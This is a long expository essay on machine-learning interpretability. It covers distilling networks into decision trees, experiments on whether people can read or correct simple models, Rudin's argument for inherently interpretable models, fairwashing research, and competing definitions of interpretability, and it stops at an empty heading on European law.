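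It is also unclear which tree people read. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the printed tree begins with a test on feature 13. The printed trees show only three levels, for legibility, while the full tree was the one that matched the network's score in the game. A reader's success with three levels would not carry over to a tree several times as deep.

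Even perfect answers would show only simulatability. A person can compare feature 13 with 0.81 without knowing whether the feature relates to ghosts, walls or fruit, and so couldn't tell a sensible rule from an absurd one. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. Their trees for landing a spacecraft avoid this problem by testing quantities such as vertical speed, but the experiment with readers didn't include those trees.

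### Noticing when the model is wrong

People often want a readable model so that they can overrule it when it makes a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used two or eight features, and people saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. All groups saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

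In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, as is usually expected of simple models. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-feature model shown as a black box, although following more closely would have improved their estimates. People with a model were more accurate on ordinary apartments than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself.

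Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however odd the combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment produced the same result with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

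In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and the harm from seeing the coefficients disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they added a warning to some screens that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse than those who didn't. With it, the two groups did about equally well, and both corrected the model more. These results fit the distraction explanation but don't rule out others, such as people trusting a calculation more once they can follow it.

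Transparency can still help people find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its coefficients. In Caruana's asthma example, researchers also found the problem by studying rules before anyone used them on patients. The people who failed to notice the three bathrooms were laypeople looking at one case at a time. A bank might therefore get more from having an analyst study its tree for a week than from showing a loan officer the path for every application.

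These experiments used only linear models, so we don't know whether a tree's path would distract people as much as a list of coefficients. But the image trees of Wan and colleagues are a reason for caution, because people often agreed with those trees when the trees were wrong.

There is even less evidence on additive models. A linear regression is an additive model whose feature shapes are all straight lines, so the results above apply to the simplest case. Curves could be easier to use, because a reader can take a value from a graph without multiplying, or harder, because there is more to look at. Nobody in these experiments was asked to work out a GAM's prediction from its curves. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used displays of GAMs and Shapley values, and reported that they trusted the displays too much despite their expertise in machine learning.

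### Language models in place of readers

Because experiments with people are expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. The language model receives an explanation of a classifier and predicts the classifier's answers on new inputs. If it predicts better with the explanation than without it, the explanation counts as useful.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the language models mostly did not need the explanation. They tested four models on classifiers that sort texts, for example by topic, by emotion or by the profession of the person described. The classifier got half the test texts wrong, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have made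 at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

Explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the language models and did not reliably raise them for the fourth. The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. In one test, where the classes were dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another used "scholarship" and "professor". Both led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

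Replacing the class names with labels like "Class 0" stops a language model from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that gave only the real name of each class. It beat all the genuine explanations of the same type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names, using several language models, and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks.

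The language models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues also didn't test trees or additive models. But people and language models could take the same shortcut with a bank's tree, by guessing that a high income and a small debt lead to a loan. Slack and colleagues prevented such guessing by using artificial data, and Lage and colleagues by asking about fictional aliens.

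Even with the shortcut closed, a language model would not be a good substitute for a human reader of trees. When the features have no names, reading a tree is just a series of comparisons, which a ten-line program can make without error on a tree of any size. People get tired, lose their place and overlook details such as a third bathroom. A substitute reader is useful for choosing the size of a tree only if it makes mistakes where people do.

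## Explain the network, replace it, or train a simple model from the start

A bank with an accurate network can keep the network and use a tree to explain it, or retire the network and let the tree decide. It can also skip the network and train a readable model directly on its loan records. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for training a readable model whenever mistakes can do serious harm. Her argument has four steps:

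1. If a student did exactly what the network does, nobody would need the network.
2. Any other student is wrong about the network on some inputs. People who can't tell which inputs those are can't trust the student, and so can't trust the network either.
3. On data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and debts, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that people can understand directly.

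In an interview with AIhub, Rudin accepts black boxes where little depends on the answer, as in advertising, and where a person can check the output afterwards.

### Perfect and imperfect students

The first step is sound if people can read the student. A decision tree that exactly reproduces a large network is a perfect student, but it is no more readable than the network. The step also assumes that whoever has the student can choose which model to use. An auditor who copies another company's credit-scoring model can't make that choice, and the copy may be the only version the auditor can study.

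Rudin gives the example of a student that agrees with the network 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. A bank that runs both models can see when they disagree and withhold the explanation, but it is much harder to notice when the student gives the same answer for a different reason. Rudin writes that most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but do not use race itself. A student could therefore imitate such a model fairly accurately with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black. She suggests calling these students "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

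Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. Its journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found an effect of race after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the race term may only have compensated for nonlinearity that the model left out. Rudin (2021) adds, in slides from a talk, that machine-learning models predicted the scores about equally well with and without race. This weakens ProPublica's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because even if COMPAS used race, a model without race could predict the scores from features correlated with it.

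An imperfect student can still help people find real faults in the original model. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that only approximated their diabetes forest, but they confirmed the suspicious pattern in the forest itself. Rudin seems to allow for this. She describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicates the type of machine and nothing about the patient, and writes that even an explanation of the network would have revealed the problem. The grade-prediction trees that left out gender showed that a student is much weaker evidence that a network has no faults.

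Rudin also objects that a black box with an explanation gives people two models to debug. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes an example. During development, the researchers found that the obvious way to read LIME's output reversed every explanation, so a feature that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. They now check their code on a model whose output always rises with one feature. Without such a check, a user might have blamed the black box for the error.

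### COMPAS and a list of three rules

To show that a simple model can match a black box, Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about a defendant, with this rule list:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
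- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS finds the best complete list, whereas C4.5 is greedy. CORELS uses mathematical results to skip most of the candidates, and it took less than a minute on this dataset.

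Anyone can see what the list leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin thinks many may not know COMPAS leaves it out. A short list also makes typing errors less likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With only three entries (age, sex and number of prior offences), it is 3%.

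But the COMPAS example is a better argument against secrecy than against neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Reoffending is also hard to predict, so a complex model is likely to be little more accurate than a simple one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest on ProPublica's Florida records, and it was right about only 67.6% of the people in the test set.

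Credit scoring is a better test. FICO's 2018 challenge asked participants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. Tan and colleagues' network and the additive model distilled from it also performed equally well on the same data.

### The accuracy gap on tabular data

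Rudin explains such ties in accuracy by the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. When data are limited, many different models can be about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. Instability can then be useful, because if repeated runs give different trees of equal accuracy, an expert can pick the most sensible one. Vidal and Ferry also see these near-ties as a chance to choose a more trustworthy model without losing accuracy. But the argument only makes an accurate simple model likely, so people still have to look for one that fits their own data.

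*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) performed best. In classification, no method was consistently best, so a bank predicting whether borrowers will repay would have to try several.

Readable models often come close to black boxes but don't always match them. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network with interpretable features beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and was level with XGBoost or slightly behind it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model made of splines had 0.900. The additive model therefore ranks about a fifth more positive-negative pairs in the wrong order (10% compared with 8.3%).

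The best black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized datasets, on which deep networks and foundation models matched or beat boosted trees. By September 2026, the untuned foundation model in *TabFM* (2026) was winning 72.1% of its comparisons with AutoGluon, which automatically tunes and combines many models.

Linear models are now far behind. In the November 2026 results in *TabAbax* (2026), tuned and combined linear models had an average rank of 80 among 99 methods. The results include a measure that *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) defines as

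improvability = (method's error − lowest error) / method's error.

These linear models had an average improvability of 34%. For example, if error is measured as 1 − AUC and the best method has an AUC of 0.90, a linear model with this improvability would have an AUC of about 0.85. A random forest with default settings had an improvability of 28%, so a complicated model can also fall well short of the best method.

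Linear models set a low standard for readable models, though. Explainable boosting machines are more flexible and beat XGBoost in Jia and colleagues' regression tests. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Rudin said that most methods, including simple ones, are equally accurate on tabular data. By late 2026 that claim was too strong as a general rule, although it may still hold for noisy problems such as predicting reoffending.

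Rudin would object that benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they don't measure how much interpretability helps people improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these led to much larger gains. But a bank could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the cleaned data.

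Accurate additive models may also be hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pairwise terms in explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that people can't compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairwise terms.

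### Using a teacher to train the replacement

Rudin objects to explaining a network, which leaves room for using one to train a better replacement. TREPAN's trees and Frosst and Hinton's soft tree both benefited from a teacher, but this doesn't show that a teacher would improve the best tree one could train without it. TREPAN beat C4.5, a greedy algorithm, and Rudin writes that such algorithms might use 200 conditions where five would do. On the Letter dataset, better training helped more than Frosst and Hinton's teacher did.

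Learning from a teacher can make the student model less accurate, as happened with Eshbaugh's linear model of medical costs. A bank that wants to replace its network should train the simple model once on the network's outputs and once directly on the data, then keep whichever version predicts better on new applicants.

### Images and text

Rudin's third step is about data with meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that researchers can still make part of the network's reasoning visible. Her example is a bird classifier with an added *prototype layer*. During training, this layer picks out typical parts of the images, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay, as prototypes. For a new photograph, the network measures how similar parts of the image are to each prototype and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to determine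 the species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

The prototype network computes its answer from these similarities, which is an advantage over a saliency map. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on a photograph of a dog, so they show which parts of the photograph the network uses but not why it classifies the photograph as a dog. But the prototype network also learns its measure of similarity. It could match two heads by their colour or by the background behind them, and the reader would have to guess which. By Lipton's standard, only the last step is transparent, as with the neural-backed trees.

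For text, the additive models of Singh and colleagues typically closed only about half of the accuracy gap to BERT, and no tree or additive model can translate a document or hold a conversation. When no readable model is accurate enough, the choice is between a black box with an explanation and one without. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those whose AI system explained its predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on healthy and diseased cases) of 83.8%, versus 79.1% for those given no explanation. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms.

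### Students that hide discrimination

So far, the people who build the student have wanted it to be accurate. A company that expects a lawsuit may want something else. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues use *fairwashing* for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values, and wrote an algorithm, LaundryML, to show how easy it is. It modifies CORELS to search for rule lists that minimise

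(1 − β) × disagreement with the black box + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often they get the favourable answer. Raising β makes the rule list look fairer but less like the black box.

The researchers trained one random forest to predict from census data who earns over $50,000 and another to predict reoffending from ProPublica's data. LaundryML then produced 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings. From the lists with at most half of the forest's unfairness, the researchers chose the one that agreed with the forest most often.

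| Data | Groups compared | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

On the income data, a company could present a rule list that agrees with its model on 90% of people but shows less than half of the real gap. A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest but the least important in the rule list. The reoffending result is less worrying because the student disagrees with the model on a quarter of cases, which should make an auditor suspicious.

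Aïvodji and colleagues also produced a separate rule list for each rejected woman in the income data, fitted to the people most similar to her. With β = 0.9, they found a list for every woman that gave the same answer as the forest and had no unfairness. This is easy to achieve, since a rule that rejects everyone in the group would meet both conditions. The result still means that an explanation of a single refusal is almost worthless as evidence of fairness.

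In the first study, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the group used to build the rule list. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that fairwashed students can still generalise to new people and even to other black boxes, which makes them hard to detect. They propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity students. If some show a gap of two points and others 15, for example, an auditor shouldn't draw conclusions from the one student the company chose.

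Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether such student models mislead people in *How do I fool you?*. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to help judges decide on bail. All of the law students rejected race and gender, and they most often chose earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two most popular facts. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so they could show it to people directly.

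They also built three high-fidelity students of this model. Each of 41 participants saw either the model or one of the students and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What people saw | Fidelity | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First student | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
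| Second student | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Third student | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Warning people that the explanations showed only correlations didn't prevent them from being misled. The student that included race and gender led people to reject the model, so explanations don't always mislead. But a company can choose one that does, and an honest company could get a misleading student by accident when features are correlated.

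Six other participants could question the model through MUSE, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that auditors should be able to ask their own questions instead of receiving a finished explanation, though six people is a very small sample.

The results partly support Rudin, because people who saw the actual rules mostly rejected them. But they judged the rules mainly by whether race and gender appeared, so they might have accepted a readable model that used postcodes as a substitute for race.

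### Whether to demand explanations at all

Geoffrey Hinton takes a position opposed to Rudin's, although he and Frosst had proposed the soft tree to make decisions easier to explain. In a 2018 interview with Wired, he argued that regulators shouldn't require AI systems to be explainable. He said that people can't explain most of what they do and make up a story if asked, so regulators should judge a network by how well it performs. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports his example of a handwritten number, which people and networks can both read but can't explain how.

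*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) answers that we expect people to give logical reasons even if the origin of their thoughts is obscure. For example, a refused loan applicant can challenge the loan officer's stated reason, even if the officer thought of it after deciding.

On 20 February 2020, Hinton made his case on Twitter by imagining a cancer patient who must choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes a reply by the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who asked about the other 10%. If the training data came mostly from white men, the AI surgeon might do worse for women and black patients.

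Suppose 80% of the patients are men, and the AI surgeon cures 95% of men and 70% of women. It still cures 90% overall, but if the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, women should choose the human. People can discover this by counting the cures in each group, without knowing how the AI surgeon works. Crawford's objection is therefore mainly a reason to measure performance in more detail, which is compatible with Hinton's position. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* calls Hinton's choice a misleading dichotomy. That choice leaves out the option Rudin would look for first, an equally good system that people can understand.

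The philosopher Alex London makes a similar argument from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium works. If that was justified, relying on an accurate black box could be too. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) discusses this argument and replies that patients are also owed answers about their treatment, which a black box may be unable to give.

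The pneumonia model's prediction for asthma patients was correct, so a test on past records would not have revealed a problem. The harm would have appeared only once a hospital acted on the prediction. Hinton's surgeon, by contrast, has a cure rate, which measures what happens to patients when the system is in use. Most models have only an accuracy score on old data, and a readable model can help people find dangers that the score doesn't reflect.

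Lipton warns that giving up accuracy for transparency could lead to more deaths in the long run. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, discusses the opposite danger, that preferring a highly accurate black box to a less accurate readable system might harm patients. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a doctor disagrees with a system but can't see its reasoning, and so has no rational way to decide who is right. Which danger is greater depends on how well doctors and patients do with each system, which accuracy scores alone don't measure.

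Legal scholars also disagree about whether to require explanations. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) argues that the law can, and sometimes should, demand them from AI systems. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, compare explanations for users with the purposes of giving reasons in law, and conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do users more harm than good. According to *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021), requiring an explanation before a system may be used would often amount to a ban, yet most people wouldn't accept a self-driving car if they were told it was safe but inexplicable.

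A law that requires an explanation also has to specify how accurate the explanation must be. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues point out that European law does not specify this, which gives dishonest companies a loophole. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses a formal trade-off between an explanation's simplicity and its error to argue that a rule demanding "full explainability" without an allowed error is unworkable.

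Rudin proposes regulating the choice of model instead. Her stricter rule would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. This would remove many black boxes like COMPAS, but she warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from building useful systems. Her weaker rule would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank could keep its network but would have to try the alternatives and disclose how much accuracy the network adds.

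## Whether interpretability needs a definition

Rudin's weaker rule requires anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This can work only if somebody decides which models count as readable. Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers used such words without defining them. Ten years later, researchers still disagree about how to respond, and some think they don't need a definition.

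### Naming the goal instead

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. In Krishnan's view, someone who demands an interpretable model mistakes one possible solution for the problem, which makes other solutions harder to see. Krishnan also argues that nobody can tell whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is the right formal definition of interpretability, because there is no adequate account of the concept to compare it with.

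A bank can check its network for discrimination and reliability without a decision tree. It can compare approvals and repayments across groups to look for discrimination, and test the network on new applicants to see whether it is reliable.

Knowing what caused an output is different from knowing whether the output was right. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of Krishnan's paper, relays its comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. A path through a decision tree is much easier to follow than neurons, but it doesn't show whether the output was right either. From "income is at most 2.5", an applicant can learn which rule the bank applied. Whether the rule is a good one depends on how often people with that income repay, and the evidence for that is in the loan records. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you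 need is…. justification* that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct.

This works for goals that people can name in advance. In the pneumonia project, nobody knew to test for the asthma problem until they saw it in a readable rule. A readable model can therefore help people find goals they forgot to name. The goals can also be as unclear as interpretability itself. Fair lending might mean equal approval rates for two groups or equal error rates, and if the groups repay at different rates, no useful model can achieve both.

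Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) agree that there are plausibly other solutions, but reply that this is no reason to stop trying to define the word, especially while researchers keep confusing it with "explainability" and "understandability".

### A meaning for each field

Rudin thinks interpretability depends on the domain, so there can be no all-purpose definition. In her view, people who build an interpretable model usually restrict its form so that it is useful to somebody or respects what people know about the subject. In credit scoring, they might require that the predicted risk never fall as the number of missed payments rises. Elsewhere they might use only a few features, though Rudin notes that this helps only in some domains.

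In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as interpretable if people can understand, or at least approximate, how it computes its output. They define it as explainable if people can also connect what they find to existing knowledge of physics. Interpretability in this sense concerns only the form of the model, so Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant.

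Under these definitions, the MsPacman tree from an earlier section is interpretable but not explainable, because it tests unnamed numbers. A small tree that lands a spacecraft by testing the spacecraft's vertical speed, also discussed earlier, can be both.

But they would cause confusion outside physics. Gambhir and colleagues count an opaque network as explainable if it is a fast copy of a simulation built on known physics and physicists understand where the copy fails. This is distillation in the opposite direction, with a transparent teacher and an opaque student. A bank that called its network "explainable" in this sense would mislead its customers.

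Some researchers go further than Rudin. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Murphy, who wrote a 2023 textbook, the view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task. But a definition can include the user as one of its variables. For example, whether a house is affordable depends on the buyer, and we can define "affordable" for any buyer by comparing the price with the buyer's income.

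### Definitions from symmetries

Barbiero and colleagues try to write such a definition using *symmetries*. A symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same, as turning a ball leaves its shape the same. Their January 2026 paper calls a model interpretable for a particular user if it meets four conditions:

- The user can predict its output. Translating an applicant's data into the user's terms and applying the user's own mental model must give the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
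- The model uses only the information in the input that matters for the answer.
- The model's variables have the same meaning as the user's words for them.
- The model belongs to a family of functions that the user can reason about.

Their example for the last condition is a model that tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of two things is true. It is interpretable for a researcher who can work with both weighted sums and functions made of several straight pieces, but not for a student who can think only in weighted sums.

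The user's predictions have to be right for every input, which is usually impossible to check one input at a time. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. The paper wrongly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is commonly estimated at around 10⁸⁰, but 10³⁰ images are still too many to check. The condition about using only relevant information makes the check more manageable because the user can ignore everything else.

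The bank's tree from the first section would probably count as interpretable to a loan officer, because it has two yes-or-no tests and uses only two familiar quantities. A tree that tests single pixels does not, because people have no concept that corresponds to the brightness of one pixel.

However, having such a tree doesn't make the bank's network interpretable, a point that researchers often blur. If the tree and the network agree on 97% of applicants, a loan officer who uses the tree to predict the network's decisions will be wrong about the other 3%, and the definition allows no exceptions.

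The successor paper, from June 2026, seems harsher on trees. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, considers a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and reduces the conditions to three. First, when the user judges that one applicant has more debt than another, the model must rank them by debt the same way. Second, the output may change only if one of the shared concepts changes. Third, the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can handle.

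In the paper's comparison of methods, decision trees and linear models get a cross for all three conditions, even though linear functions are the paper's main example of something a user can handle. A cross means that the method doesn't guarantee the property. Tree-learning algorithms, for example, assume that the input features already mean something to the reader. When they do, as with income and debt, a tree can still meet the conditions. The paper's list of manageable functions includes those that stay constant within regions, which is what a tree computes. But the paper also says that the user must fix the boundaries of those regions, whereas algorithms such as CART and TREPAN choose their own, so a loan officer would have to accept each threshold.

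Such definitions have the advantage of being testable. Barbiero and colleagues made increasingly red copies of an image and checked whether three models that process images and text could rank them by redness. The models made many mistakes, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. The models' representation of "red" therefore differs from what people mean by the word.

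But the definitions leave whoever applies them to decide how much complexity a user can handle, which is the hardest question. Barbiero and colleagues write that once the premises are fixed, whether a model is interpretable is a formal matter that requires no user study. The user's capacity is one of those premises, and it matters because a function that is constant within regions can have eight regions or two thousand. Barbiero and colleagues note that nobody could make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions, but they don't say where the limit lies. Only experiments with readers, like those by Slack and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues, could find that limit.

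The June paper also concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Its evidence includes a small language model that combines a readable part, based on concepts, with an unrestricted part. The combined model predicts text nearly as well as an ordinary language model of similar size, but most of its accuracy comes from the unrestricted part, which nobody can read. With that part switched off, it does about as badly as a model that uses only concepts, whose *perplexity* (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word) is more than ten times that of the ordinary model.

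Suppose a bank built its credit score in the same way, and an applicant got +1.6 from the readable part and −2.0 from the unrestricted part. The bank would refuse the loan, and the applicant couldn't find out why. She could find out roughly how much a smaller debt would raise her score, because training encourages the full model to respond to such changes the way the readable part does. But by the paper's definition, the full model isn't interpretable, since its output can change even when no concept changes.

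### Judging by use

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by what people can do with it. They call research *actionable* if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and those decisions serve some purpose outside interpretability research. Research is more concrete the more precisely it describes what to do, and more validated the better someone has shown that doing it helps.

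They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. For example, a technique for steering a language model through its internal features should work better than rewriting the prompt. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often worked better. This standard is hard to meet. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

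By this standard, the Pong tree of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama does very well, because they used it to find a repair that a program proved to work. The tree extracted from the diabetes forest is less well validated. It gave a hospital a good reason not to use the forest to allocate preventive care, but nobody measured whether patients did better as a result.

This approach is attractive because researchers who disagree about what "interpretable" means can still agree on whether patients did better. But an explanation can also change decisions by misleading people. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, most people trusted the student models that hid the original model's use of race and gender. Excluding such cases requires checking whether the decisions were good, and Orgad and colleagues do ask for evidence that people perform better. That requires naming a goal first, as Krishnan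 recommends.

Orgad and colleagues discuss the objection that researchers should be free to follow their curiosity because nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. They reply that they are proposing a standard for judging the field and don't expect every project to be useful immediately. But a bank couldn't use a standard for research to decide whether a particular tree is interpretable.

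### Explanation, understanding and knowledge

Erasmus and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from using several words as if they meant the same thing. On one standard philosophical account, you explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. The toy network's formulas, together with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, entail a score of 1, so they explain that score. A network with a billion weights has the same kind of explanation, only much longer. Adding premises doesn't make a deduction less valid, so on this view every network is explainable.

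Neural networks get harder to understand as they grow, and how hard they are to understand depends on the person. Erasmus and colleagues define *interpretation* as people turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Distilling a whole network into a tree is a *global* interpretation, while LIME's is *local*. An interpretation works by *approximation* if the new model only resembles the old one, and by *isomorphism* if the new model does the same thing in a different form.

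This leads them to observe that a small tree is easier to understand partly because it leaves things out. As the tree becomes more faithful to the network, that benefit disappears, until all that remains is whatever people gain from seeing the same process as a tree. Exact conversions of large ReLU networks are the extreme case, with hardly any benefit left.

The account depends on the phrase "easier to understand", and Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that one must decide what makes an explanation understandable before judging whether an interpretation has succeeded. The definition is also comparative, so pruning a tree from 1,800 tests to 1,700 could count as a successful interpretation even though nobody could grasp either tree as a whole.

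In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, *structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware used. Creel argues that people can often get one of these when they can't get the others, and should look for the one their task requires.

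The only kind of transparency a distilled tree offers is functional, and even that is approximate. If a clerk enters an applicant's debt as 20 instead of 2, the tree can show that the network tends to refuse people with debts above 3, but only a record of the run can show that the network received 20.

Creel deliberately considers only opacity that troubles skilled users, which leaves out most loan applicants. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that "transparent" sometimes describes a property of a system and sometimes describes what humans are in a position to know about it. In the second sense, a decision tree can be transparent to the analyst who built it but opaque to a rejected applicant.

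### Current practice

None of these proposals has settled how researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable." Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three conflicting positions in the literature. Some researchers hold that interpretable models are explainable by default, some hold the reverse, and others use the words interchangeably.

Ringer and Tokic's August 2026 paper on pruning control policies is a typical example of the vagueness. They measure interpretability by the number of leaves, and write that this captures the complexity of a function regardless of how it is written down. That isn't quite true, because one of their own steps merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which lowers the number of leaves without changing any of the tree's decisions.

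They also write that studies with human subjects have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies, citing Freitas (2014) and Lipton. Lipton's paper is a critical review of the concept and contains no such study. Lipton even argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Freitas (2014) is a position paper on classification models, so it is at best indirect evidence about control policies. The experiment by Slack and colleagues would have been a better citation, although they tested only small trees and a tiny network on artificial data.

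Ringer and Tokic concede that the number of leaves may not be a sufficient measure of interpretability, that people might find a larger tree with clearer features easier to read, and that user studies are still necessary. Their results are clear if one replaces "more interpretable" with "fewer leaves". Lipton asked for this kind of precision, which doesn't require researchers to agree on a general definition.

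### Transparency and explanation in European law

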